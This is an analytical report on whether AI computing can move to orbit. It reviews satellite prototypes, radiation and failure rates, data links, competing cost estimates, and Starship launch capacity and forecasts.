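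The flight showed that a data-centre TPU can survive a launch, during which individual components can experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). But the satellite generates at most 1 kW and can run only one of its chips at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) gives 15 minutes and attributes the limit to heat. With such short runs, the prototype cannot show that a satellite can cool AI chips working around the clock.

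Google intends to run the prototype for a year and study how radiation affects the chips, but it may see very few errors. Based on the beam test, a chip that runs continuously should have about nine silent errors a year. A single chip that runs for 20 minutes on every orbit would have about two, which is too few to confirm or correct the predicted rate.

Starcloud's first satellite launched earlier, in November 2025, with an Nvidia H100, a processor common in ground data centres. It ran Google's open model Gemma, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, and trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. A single processor on the ground can train a model like that in minutes, so the exercise showed that the software works in orbit but showed little about training at scale. The satellite has since processed radar data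 for Capella Space, which operates radar satellites. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reported that a second, less powerful Nvidia processor, an A6000, failed during the launch. One failure is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that launch can destroy a chip.

Starcloud scheduled its next satellite for October 2026, with several H100s and one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to Quartz. Its large deployable radiator would make it a better test of cooling.

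China's Three-Body constellation, in orbit since May 2025, comes closest to a working cluster of computing satellites. Its laser links carry up to 100 Gbps, about a hundredth of the Suncatcher target. That is ample for passing images and results between satellites, but far too slow for a large training run.

Lonestar, a Florida company, wants to store data on and around the Moon. It flew a small storage unit on the Athena lander in early 2025 and reported successful tests on the way. The lander fell over on arrival and lost power within about a day. Storage needs little electricity and makes little heat, so the flight has almost no bearing on AI computing.

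### Failure without repair

When a TPU fails on the ground, a technician replaces it. Google's researchers say this is impractical in space and suggest launching spare chips instead. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that upkeep is 10 times, and perhaps 100 times, as expensive and complex in orbit.

Two robotic servicing missions failed in 2026. In July, Katalyst Space launched a spacecraft to attach to NASA's Swift telescope and raise the telescope's orbit. Within weeks the spacecraft lost two of the three spinning wheels that control its direction, and NASA abandoned the attempt in August (Foust, 2026, *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure*). In November, Starfish Space gave up on its first Otter servicing spacecraft after losing contact with it (Wall, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*).

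Both were first flights, and the technology may mature, but cost looks like a bigger obstacle than engineering. NASA's contract for the Swift mission was worth $30 million, while the computing hardware on a 100 kW satellite costs about $2.6 million at Forethought's price. Repair visits would have to become much cheaper before it made sense to send one to fix a rack.

Meta's training run gives a rough idea of how many spare chips a satellite would need. Meta attributed 148 of its interruptions to faulty processors. If each of those meant replacing a chip, about 6% of the chips would fail in a year. Without repairs, 73% would still work after five years, and the satellite would average 86% of its original capacity over that time. To still have full capacity after five years, the operator would have to launch 36% more chips, which would add about $900,000 to the cost of a 100 kW satellite.

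That may not be worthwhile. The cheap silicon solar cells discussed earlier keep only 66% of their output after five years, so the power supply would shrink faster than the number of working chips. An operator could let both decline and launch new satellites with better chips. The average also doesn't show the failures that matter most on a small satellite. If its only coolant pump or main power converter breaks, all 72 processors stop. Designers must either duplicate such parts, which adds mass, or accept losing whole satellites.

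Failure rates in orbit will probably be higher than Meta's, because launch and radiation add causes of failure that don't affect chips on the ground. Nobody has flown enough AI chips to measure the difference.

### Getting answers to the ground

Turyshev compares computing jobs by their communication intensity, the amount of data sent to the ground divided by the energy the computers use. The highest intensity a satellite can sustain is the average rate at which it can send data divided by its IT power. If a job's intensity is higher than that, the chips sit idle while results wait to be sent.

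A 100 kW satellite that could use a 100 Gbps laser link, the speed of Starlink's, all the time could transfer at most 450 gigabytes (GB) per kilowatt-hour. A satellite without a relay network can send data to the ground only while passing over a ground station. NASA's TBIRD experiment demonstrated 200 Gbps by laser from low orbit to the ground in 2023, but clouds block lasers and each pass lasts only minutes. With half an hour of contact a day at that speed, the 100 kW satellite could transfer at most 19 GB per kilowatt-hour. The table compares these limits with three kinds of work, using round figures for illustration.

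| Work or link | Assumption | Data per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 4 kilobytes for 0.3 watt-hours | 0.013 GB |
| Generated images | 1 megabyte for 1 watt-hour | 1 GB |
| Ceiling, direct laser to the ground | 200 Gbps for half an hour a day | 19 GB |
| Ceiling, relay network | 100 Gbps all day | 450 GB |
| Streaming stored video | 100 Gbps from a 1 kW server | 45,000 GB |

Text traffic would be far below either ceiling. A gigawatt of computers generating text would send down only about 30 Gbps, less than one good laser link carries. Users would also send up long documents and video, but the links have plenty of room for them. Streaming video would exceed even the higher ceiling a hundredfold, so orbital data centres could not take over ordinary internet traffic.

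Brandon Karpf doubted that customers would accept inference from orbit because of the delay. Whether he is right depends on the relay network. Satellites in the dawn–dusk orbit are always above places where it is roughly dawn or dusk, so a user on the equator at noon is a quarter of the way around the world from the nearest one. Light takes about 75 milliseconds to cover that distance and return. Few users would notice, because chatbots often take several times as long to produce their first word. Karpf's objection is much stronger without a relay. For example, Google sent the prompt for its haiku during one pass over a ground station, and the poem came back when the satellite was over Svalbard.

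### Which work suits orbit

Processing satellite images is the work best suited to orbit, because only the results, such as the position of a ship, have to be sent down. A bit flip spoils only one image, and customers get results sooner. However, the market is small and will probably never require gigawatts of power.

The most promising large-scale work is batch inference, which handles requests that can wait hours for an answer, such as summarising an archive or labelling millions of photographs. If other AI chips are as sensitive as Google's TPU, a 72-processor rack would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 36 hours. It could then reload the model and repeat the interrupted jobs. It would also have a silent error about every 14 hours, and an operator could catch some of these by running important jobs twice. Satellites in orbits that cross the Earth's shadow could pause batch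 work during the eclipse so that they need less battery capacity.

Interactive inference, such as running a chatbot, uses the same chips but cannot wait until the satellite reaches its next ground station. It therefore suits a company with its own relay network, which gives SpaceX an advantage over Starcloud or Google. When a satellite fails or moves out of reach, the service must also hand its users over to another satellite, which then needs the conversation so far.

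Large training runs are the least suited to orbit, even though they send very little data to the ground. A run that reads 60 terabytes of text and uses 20 gigawatt-hours needs only about 3 megabytes per kilowatt-hour, well below either ceiling. The difficulty is the traffic between satellites, which Turyshev's measure leaves out. Sixteen thousand chips would fill more than 220 one-rack satellites, which would all have to exchange data at speeds not yet achieved between spacecraft. An uncorrectable memory error would also occur somewhere in the group every ten minutes. Researchers are working on training methods that exchange data less often, which would ease the communication problem. Google's two satellites in 2027 should show whether the fast links work in orbit, but they will carry too few chips to show how memory errors would affect a large run.

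## Comparing the cost of computing in orbit and on the ground

AI inference may work on a satellite, but it makes commercial sense only if it costs less in orbit than on the ground or if customers will pay more for it. Published estimates of the cost of computing in orbit range from a twentieth of the cost on the ground to more than three times as much. Most of the difference comes from which costs are included in each estimate.

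### One kilowatt for five years

A fair comparison adds up the full cost of running one kilowatt of IT power in orbit and on the ground for the same number of years, including chips, electricity, buildings or satellites, launch, spares, and the capacity lost as hardware fails. Five years is a convenient period because AI chips and low-orbit satellites both last about that long.

The most obvious saving in orbit is electricity. Suppose a ground data centre pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses 20% more power than its chips do. Each kilowatt of chips then uses about $630 of electricity a year, or $3,150 in five years. The cost of launch alone would equal that saving at $315 per kilogram if the satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt of chips, at $105 if it weighs 30 kg, and at $79 if it weighs 40 kg, the figure that the independent estimates support.

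An orbital operator also avoids the ground building and its power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts these and other non-computing costs at $14 billion per gigawatt, or $14,000 per kilowatt. They outlast several generations of chips, so only part of that belongs to any five years. In its model of annual costs, Epoch AI, a research group, charges 13% of construction cost a year, which covers both wear and the cost of the money. Over five years that comes to $9,100, nearly three times the electricity bill. Without chips, the ground therefore costs about $12,250 per kilowatt. (Staff, maintenance and taxes would add one or two thousand dollars, but an orbital operator has staff, ground stations and insurance to pay for too.)

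Starcloud expects its satellites to cost less than $5 per watt without chips, or up to $5,000 per kilowatt, according to *Crunching the numbers* (2026). That figure and the launch cost both need two adjustments. The first is for financing. Epoch AI puts the annual capital cost of servers at 24% of their purchase price, and the same rate should apply to a satellite with a similar life, so each dollar spent at the start becomes $1.20 over five years. The second is for lost capacity. A chip that fails in orbit leaves its share of the panels and radiators idle, and Forethought estimates that an operator needs 38% more of everything except chips to compensate. Together the adjustments turn each dollar into about $1.66, so the satellite and its launch can cost at most $7,400 per kilowatt before adjustment without making orbit more expensive than the ground.

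The table gives the launch price at which orbit breaks even, first against electricity alone and then in the full comparison.

| Mass per kilowatt | Launch equals five years' electricity | Full comparison, satellite at $5 per watt | Full comparison, satellite at $3 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $315 per kg | $240 | $440 |
| 20 kg | $158 | $120 | $220 |
| 30 kg | $105 | $80 | $147 |
| 40 kg | $79 | $60 | $110 |

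The price of the satellite matters as much as the price of the launch. *Crunching the numbers* estimates that today's Starlink satellites cost around $22 per watt. At that price, computing in orbit would cost more than computing on the ground even if launches were free.

### Why free electricity saves so little

Chips cost the same in both places and make up most of the total cost. Forethought's estimate is $25,600 per kilowatt, or about $30,700 over five years with the cost of capital included. That brings the total on the ground to roughly $43,000 per kilowatt. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year gives $42,500 per kilowatt over the same period.

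Epoch AI assumes a higher electricity price, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, but also that the data centre draws only 71% of its full power on average. Electricity then costs about $590 a year for each kilowatt, so getting it free would cut the total by 7%. Even if the satellite and its launch cost nothing, the total would fall by less than a third, because the operator would still have to buy the chips.

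The life of the chips matters far more than the cost of electricity. Epoch AI calculates that if the chips lasted three years, the annual cost per megawatt would rise from $8.5 million to about $13 million. The increase is more than seven times the whole electricity bill. An operator who saved on power by going to orbit but lost two years of chip life to radiation, launch damage or a failed pump would be much worse off.

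### What a launch costs now

SpaceX today charges around $1,500 per kilogram on its Falcon Heavy and $3,400 on the smaller Falcon 9, assuming a full rocket, according to *Crunching the numbers*. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch on the Falcon Heavy costs $60,000 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of the chips.

SpaceX itself pays perhaps a quarter of those prices, or roughly $375 to $850 per kilogram. It can launch its own satellites at cost while Starcloud and Google cannot, which explains several disagreements among the published estimates.

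Forethought's projections for Starship are also costs, not prices. It estimates about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX throws the whole rocket away, $228 if the booster flies ten times, $93 if both stages fly ten times and $51 if both fly 25 times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate a similar $460 without reuse, but less than $60 with ten flights. They estimate that if SpaceX kept a profit margin of 75%, the price to customers would be under $250. With that margin, SpaceX could reach the break-even prices in the table above several years before any competitor that has to buy launches from it.

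Google's researchers also extrapolated from SpaceX's past prices, which have fallen by about 20% per kilogram each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Starting from Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched, reaching $200 takes nearly ten doublings, or another 370,000 tonnes. The result is sensitive to the starting point, as the researchers point out. They also think launches are unlikely to grow that fast without large new constellations to pay for them. Orbital data centres are the obvious candidate, but they depend on cheap launches, so the projection is partly circular.

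### Where the published estimates part company

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space start-up Varda, publishes the most widely quoted comparison as an online calculator. Its July 2026 estimate for one gigawatt over five years was $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. *Crunching the numbers* lists the inputs as launch at $500 per kilogram and satellites at 37 watts per kilogram (27 kg per kilowatt) and $22 per watt. For one gigawatt, launch costs $13.5 billion and the satellites cost $22 billion, so Starlink hardware adds more to the total than launch does.

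With Starcloud's own figures of 70 watts per kilogram and $5 per watt, the orbital total falls to $16.7 billion, 5% above the total on the ground. A launch price of $200 per kilogram lowers it to $12.1 billion, and a processor failure rate of 5% a year instead of 9% lowers it further, to $11.1 billion. Starcloud's chief executive says processors have worked better in space than the company expected, but would not share exact figures. The company's estimates may be optimistic, because it needs investors and customers, and nobody has yet built a satellite of this kind for $5 per watt.

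McCalip leaves out chips because data centres need them both in orbit and on the ground. That is reasonable for finding the difference in dollars, but it inflates the ratio. With $25.6 billion of chips included on each side, orbit costs 1.85 times as much as the ground in his original case, rather than three times as much.

Bain & Company, a consultancy, includes the cost of chips and finds that 100 MW of computing in orbit would cost roughly 50% more per kilowatt today than on the ground. The premium is this small partly because Bain prices Falcon 9 launches at about $600 per kilogram, which is close to SpaceX's own cost and less than a fifth of what customers pay. Two of Bain's statements are hard to reconcile. It says that launching 100 MW at that price would cost more than the computing hardware. At Forethought's hardware price, this implies a mass of at least 43 kg per kilowatt. But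 Bain also says that a gigawatt would need about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights carrying 23 tonnes each, which implies 23 kg per kilowatt. Bain expects orbit to become competitive once launch costs $50 to $100 per kilogram, possibly by the mid-2030s.

*Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) paper by Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026), estimates that 20 years of computing costs $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Processors make up about half the orbital total, so they alone cost more than the entire ground data centre, including its chips. BCG must therefore have assumed that computing in orbit needs many more chips, or more expensive ones. Failures probably explain much of the extra spending on chips, since BCG starts from a failure rate of 30%.

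In BCG's improved scenario, launch prices fall by 67%, to about $500 per kilogram, and satellites weigh half as much. The starting cost of $30 billion to launch a gigawatt implies 20 kg per kilowatt, so halving the weight would meet SpaceX's target of 10 kg. Computing in orbit would still cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground with a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate. With fully reusable Starships, larger satellites and a 5% failure rate, the premium shrinks to 10%. Until failure rates are measured, any premium between 10% and 80% is defensible.

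Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram is the easiest to misread because it comes from comparing launch costs only with electricity bills. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a Starlink satellite weighing 575 kg and generating about 28 kW, and spread its launch cost over five years. They got $14,700 per kilowatt per year at a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, and $810 at $200 per kilogram. US data centres spend between $570 and $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt. The calculation leaves out both the cost of building the satellite and the savings from not needing buildings on the ground, and the researchers say it is not a full economic analysis. It also assumes a mass of about 20 kg per kilowatt. At 40 kg, the $810 would become about $1,600.

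Turyshev compares the cost of launching and building a satellite with the cost of the ground infrastructure it replaces, leaving out chips and electricity. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction must cost no more than $250 per kilogram to break even if ground infrastructure costs $10,000 per kilowatt, and no more than $1,000 per kilogram if it costs $40,000. Each additional $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram. The $1,000 limit is generous to orbit, because a building that costs $40,000 per kilowatt lasts much longer than a satellite.

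| Estimate | What it compares | Launch price at which orbit breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company | Total cost, chips included | $50–100 per kg |
| Forethought | Total cost over five years, chips included | About $100 |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launch against electricity only | About $200 |
| Turyshev | Launch plus satellite construction against ground infrastructure | $250–1,000 for both together |
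| McCalip's calculator with Starcloud's inputs | Everything except chips | About $450 |
| Elbert and colleagues | Total cost over 20 years, chips included | None found; 10% dearer at best |

Estimates that include more of the costs tend to give lower launch-price thresholds. Forethought finds that orbital solar panels match off-grid solar power on the ground at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and become cheaper than any present source of electricity at about $50. Both figures cover only energy. Its threshold for whole data centres is $100 per kilogram, which depends on cheap satellites. Subtracting launch and spares from Forethought's totals leaves only about $3 to $5 per watt for building the satellites.

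All of these parties have an interest in the result. Consultancies sell advice to companies deciding where to invest, and the BCG article ends with advice to business leaders, investors and policymakers to prepare now. McCalip works for a space company, although his default result is the least favourable to orbit. Google, which buys huge amounts of electricity and is testing its own satellites, could gain from either result. A reader can correct for these interests by changing the inputs, which is possible in McCalip's calculator but not in the consultancies' articles.

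### Starcloud's comparison of $8.2 million with $167 million

*Why we should train AI in space*, a 2024 white paper from Starcloud, gives orbit a much larger advantage. It estimates the ten-year cost of a 40 MW cluster at $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on the ground. The ground figure consists of $140 million for electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, $7 million for cooling and $20 million for backup power. The orbital figure includes $5 million for launch, $2 million for solar cells and $1.2 million for radiation shielding.

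The electricity figure is correct, since 40 megawatts running for ten years at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $140 million. The launch figure is right only at about $30 per kilogram, which Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* contrasts with $3,000 to $3,500 for a Falcon 9. Even at that price, $5 million would launch only 167 tonnes, or about 4 kg per kilowatt, a tenth of what independent analysts expect. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the cluster would weigh 1,600 tonnes and cost $48 million to launch at $30 per kilogram, or $2.4 billion at today's $1,500.

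The white paper also leaves out most of the satellites' cost. At the $5 per watt that Starcloud now quotes, 40 MW of satellites would cost up to $200 million, more than the white paper's total for the ground, and they would probably need replacing once within the ten years. On the other hand, the white paper treats the ground building as costing the same as the satellite's enclosure. This makes orbit look worse by comparison, because a 40 MW site costs about $560 million before its computers.

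Starcloud's comparison leaves out the cost of chips for both the orbital and the ground data centre. One set of chips for 40 MW costs about $1 billion, and adding that to both sides of Starcloud's otherwise unchanged figures reduces the saving from 95% to 13%. The first thing to check about a ratio like twenty to one is whether it includes the chips.

### SpaceX's case

Musk's argument assumes the 100 kW per tonne examined earlier. At that ratio, a gigawatt of satellites weighs 10,000 tonnes and costs $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, as *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* calculates, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build the same capacity on the ground. Musk says the satellites have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs" after launch.

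SpaceX also has advantages that a general comparison misses. It pays only what its launches cost, without a launch provider's markup. It already builds satellites by the thousand, and the estimated cost of successive Starlink models has fallen from $32 to $22 per watt, including antennas. BCG notes that a company that builds, launches and operates its own satellites keeps the profit that suppliers would otherwise take at each stage.

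Computing in orbit can be cheaper than on the ground if satellites weigh 10 kg per kilowatt and cost $5 per watt, and launch costs $100 per kilogram. The satellite and its launch would then cost $6,000 per kilowatt, or $9,900 with financing and spares, compared with $12,250 on the ground. But chips make up most of the total cost, so the saving is only about 5% of the total. With satellites at $3 per watt, it would be about 13%. That would be useful to a company buying gigawatts, but one wrong assumption about mass or failures could erase it.

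### The sceptics' case

Sceptics mainly argue that orbital data centres need several improvements at once to compete on cost. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* lists three: launch prices must fall sevenfold to $200 per kilogram, the cost of satellite hardware must halve to $11 per watt, and each kilogram of satellite must deliver 80 watts instead of 40. Even then, the satellite and its launch would cost $13,500 per kilowatt before financing or spares, compared with $12,250 for a ground site connected to the grid. Orbit would be cheaper only when compared with more expensive ground sites, such as the one in McCalip's model, which relies on gas generators.

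Lux Research objects that the same solar and cooling equipment lasts far longer on Earth. A panel in orbit gets three to five times as much sunlight, but if it burns up after five years, it has produced only as much energy as a ground panel does in 15 to 25 years, and ground panels commonly last that long. Orbit's remaining advantages are that it needs few batteries and provides the energy sooner.

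Ground costs can fall too. *Crunching the numbers* notes that replacing McCalip's gas generators with solar power might save $1 billion to $2 billion per gigawatt, and that construction could be much cheaper in a sunny, low-wage country such as India. Daniel Thorpe of JLL, a property company with an interest in ground sites, told TechTarget that chips become obsolete faster than the satellites carrying them. Owners of data centres on the ground can replace the chips and keep the building.

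Comparing costs per kilowatt also assumes that a kilowatt does equal work in orbit and on the ground, which is not true for training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that, with today's laser links, training a large model would cost over 100 times as much in orbit. Cost models that show orbit near parity therefore apply to inference, not training. Data links to the ground need not add much to the cost of inference. At one cent per gigabyte, a price in the range Turyshev considers, they would cost about a dollar a year for a kilowatt of chips generating text continuously.

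SpaceX itself warned investors, in its filing before the June 2026 share sale, that orbital AI computing relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). It also said that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year might be "difficult or impossible to determine". Three months before the warning became public, Musk had called space-based AI a "no-brainer", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

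The warning shows that SpaceX was not willing to promise investors, in a document with legal consequences, what Musk promises in public. It does not show that SpaceX privately doubts the plan, because US law requires companies to list such risks, and lawyers word them broadly to protect the company if investors later sue.

### Paying more to compute sooner

Computing in orbit could be worth its price even if it isn't cheaper than computing on the ground, provided it is available sooner. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip developer Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX "just needs to be faster" than builders on the ground. He said that waiting times for generators are approaching ten years, and that even free processors would be useless to a company that couldn't power them. *Crunching the numbers* cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the world's data-centre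 capacity due in 2026 could be late, compared with 26% in 2025.

The value of starting sooner depends on how much the computing earns. Forethought estimates that running a gigawatt of computing for five years costs $37.6 billion on the grid and $48.2 billion in orbit, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. That is about $7,500 and $9,600 per kilowatt per year. Suppose a company can sell the computing for $11,000 per kilowatt per year and has enough chips for only one of the two sites. Its yearly profit per kilowatt would be $1,400 in orbit and $3,500 on the ground. Over the next five years, orbit would make more profit only if the ground site opened more than three years after the orbital one. A company with enough chips for both would build both, since each makes a profit.

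At today's launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, the extra launch cost alone would add more than $50 billion to the orbital total, so no plausible delay on the ground would justify orbit. If AI companies are racing each other, the first year of extra computing may be worth more to them than its selling price, which would favour whichever place can supply it first.

A ground site that generates its own power avoids the queue for a grid connection, so it is orbit's main competitor on speed. Forethought's most expensive version, with solar panels and enough batteries to run without the grid, costs $42.5 billion, 13% more than a grid-connected site. On the assumptions above, it would beat orbit if it opened within about two years. Forethought's cheaper version, with solar panels and gas backup, costs slightly less than a grid-connected site, but it needs turbines, which have their own waiting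 list.

SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* argues that orbital data centres make sense if demand for AI outgrows every source of power on the ground, including on-site generation, and if radiators, solar arrays and launches all become much cheaper. Data centres that generate their own power still need land and local consent, so widespread building pauses would strengthen the case for orbit even if turbines and batteries were plentiful.

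## Estimating how soon and how much computing could move to orbit

A company might pay extra for computing in orbit if it arrived years before a site on the ground could open. How soon it can arrive is limited by whichever is slowest of rockets, satellite factories and chips, and rockets are the easiest of the three to check.

### From gigawatts to flights

The number of flights needed is the computing capacity in kilowatts times the mass per kilowatt, divided by the payload of one flight. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so at SpaceX's target of 10 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of capacity weighs 10,000 tonnes. SpaceX designed the current version of Starship to lift 100 tonnes and return both stages for reuse, according to its share-sale prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). One gigawatt therefore takes 100 flights at 10 kg per kilowatt, 300 at 30 kg,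 and 400 at the 40 kg that independent estimates support.

The world's data centres are on course to draw about 59 GW more on average in 2030 than in 2025. Putting that much computing in orbit would take about 5,900 flights carrying 100 tonnes each if the satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, and 23,600 if they weighed 40 kg. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. If all of that had been AI satellites, they would have provided 740 MW at 10 kg per kilowatt, or 185 MW at 40 kg.

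SpaceX's long-term plan to add 100 GW a year would take "thousands of launches per year", according to the prospectus. At 10 kg per kilowatt and 100 tonnes a flight, it would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day. SpaceX is designing later Starships to carry twice as much, which would reduce the total to 5,000. If the mass were 40 kg per kilowatt, 100-tonne flights would have to number 40,000 a year.

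Mass matters so much that it is worth checking first in any forecast. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* allows a little over 16 tonnes for 1,000 processors, or 16 kg each. At the power of an Nvidia GB200 rack, that is about 10 kg per kilowatt, the same as SpaceX's target. But the rack used on the ground already weighs 19 kg per processor, without solar panels or a radiator.

Satellites also wear out, and if each lasts five years, a constellation of a million needs about 550 replacements a day. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Amazon cited this figure in its objection to SpaceX's application. If each Starship carries 40 satellites, maintaining the constellation takes about 14 launches a day.

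### What Starship has delivered

Starship had flown 15 times by early December 2026. The first 13 flights were suborbital, including Flight 13 in July, which carried 20 of SpaceX's new V3 Starlink internet satellites (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*).

Starship's Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 V3 satellites. Boyle (2026) reported in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. SpaceX had planned a 10-hour mission but ended it after nearly two orbits.

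Flight 15, on 13 and 14 November, went better. The upper stage released another 26 satellites, stayed up for about 22 hours and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it for the first time, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too but diverted it out to sea and lost it. Xinhua reported a splashdown, while EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026) reported that the booster exploded first.

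Starship has therefore put 52 working satellites into orbit in total. SpaceX expects a single flight to carry up to 60.

Cheap launches depend on reuse, which SpaceX has only partly demonstrated with Starship. *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (Smith, 2026) reports that the tower caught boosters on Flights 5, 7 and 8 but has caught none since. SpaceX flew two of those boosters again in 2025, but it has never flown an upper stage twice or recovered both stages from the same flight. The launch prices at which orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground are based on both stages flying ten times or more.

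Starship is flying more often. Flight 14 came 66 days after Flight 13, and Flight 15 came 46 days after that. SpaceX is aiming to launch Flight 16 on 16 December at the earliest, 33 days after Flight 15, which would be the shortest gap between Starship flights (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). Flight 16 will carry 26 more V3 satellites on a new booster and a new upper stage (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). If it flies on time, Starship will have made five flights in 2026.

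SpaceX's smaller Falcon rockets give some idea of how quickly Starship flights could increase. They flew 18 times in 2017, when SpaceX began reusing boosters routinely, and about 165 times in 2025, a ninefold increase in eight years. The same growth would take Starship from five flights in 2026 to about 45 in 2034. SpaceX has more money and experience now than in 2017, so it may do much better, but its plans require growth many times faster.

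### Permission to launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, allows SpaceX 25 Starship launches a year from its Texas site, Starbase. SpaceX wants 100 a year in a first phase and up to 456 "within several years", according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). The FAA's environmental review of the increase is at an early stage. The agency was collecting comments on what the review should cover until 7 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026), and has yet to publish a draft.

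SpaceX has also applied for up to 76 launches a year from Cape Canaveral in Florida, according to Bower (2026), in *Proposal*, and is preparing a pad at the neighbouring Kennedy Space Center. A $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana would open in 2029 at the earliest.

The table converts launch rates into computing on the assumption that every flight carries a full 100 tonnes of AI satellites. This is generous, because Starship must also launch Starlinks and fly NASA missions.

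| Starship flights a year | Where the number comes from | GW a year at 10 kg per kW | At 30 kg | At 40 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pace in 2026 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25 | Present limit at Starbase | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 100 | First phase proposed for Starbase | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 532 | Second phase plus Cape Canaveral | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | SpaceX's plan for 100 GW a year | 100 | 33 | 25 |

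Demand on the ground is growing by about 12 GW a year. Even 532 flights a year would carry less than half of that at SpaceX's own target mass per kilowatt, and about a tenth at 40 kg per kilowatt.

Government forecasts of launch activity are too uncertain to help much. The FAA's projections range from about 500 to 10,000 launches a year (Johnson 2026, *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*). The agency has proposed a rule that would let it waive 13 federal laws in launch licensing, including the one that requires environmental reviews. If the rule takes effect, SpaceX could get its permits sooner than under the usual process.

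### Satellite factories and chips

In August 2026, Musk described the first Starmind satellite, AI1, as carrying an Nvidia system that averages 175 kW. One gigawatt would take about 5,700 such satellites. Through Starlink, SpaceX has more experience of mass-producing satellites than any other company.

AI1 is much bigger, though, with 250 kW of solar panels, about five times as much as a V3 Starlink. The panels for one gigawatt of AI1 satellites would equip roughly 28,000 V3 Starlinks. SpaceX says it will be the first company to build satellites on the scale of car manufacturing. BCG finds that no operator yet has the full capacity to mass-produce satellite bodies, solar arrays and radiators for orbital data centres, and warns that manufacturers must redesign each of these for high volumes without losing performance.

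SpaceX also needs around 600,000 processors for each gigawatt. It plans to make them through Terafab, a venture with Tesla and Intel whose long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year. The prospectus describes only a general framework agreed with Tesla, and the partners have not settled the projects, timetable or spending. New chip factories take years to build, so the first orbital data centres will probably compete with those on the ground for processors.

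Forethought thinks that by the time Starship launches are cheap and frequent enough, chip production may have become the main limit. In that case, each processor launched would be one fewer for the ground. Launching a processor would add to the world's total computing only if it would otherwise have sat unused for lack of electricity.

### The forecasts and how they have held up

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main condition |
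|---|---|---|
| Musk, early 2026 | Space is the cheapest place for AI in two or three years | Cheap, frequent Starship flights |
| Musk, August 2026 | First AI1 launch in late 2027, "significant scale" in 2028 | Satellite and rocket both ready |
| SpaceX prospectus | Deployment begins "as early as 2028" | Technologies not yet proven |
| Forethought | Necessary launch cost and cadence in 3 to 5 years, no meaningful share of computing before 2030 | Starship stays on track |
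| BCG | Feasible at scale in 5 to 10 years, 10–15% of the AI data-centre market by 2040 | Better cooling and mass production |
| Google | Launch below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s | Launch volume keeps growing |

Musk's dates are the earliest and have moved most. On 12 August, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that he had promised Starmind launches from early 2027 and 10 GW in orbit by the end of that year (Васин, 2026, *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»*). Twelve days later, Musk said the Nvidia system would come in the fourth quarter of 2027 and significant scale in 2028. The early 2027 date may not have slipped, since those launches may have been prototypes. The 10 GW target was never realistic, because at SpaceX's own target mass it would have taken 1,000 full Starships in a year, 40 times as many as Starbase is allowed to launch.

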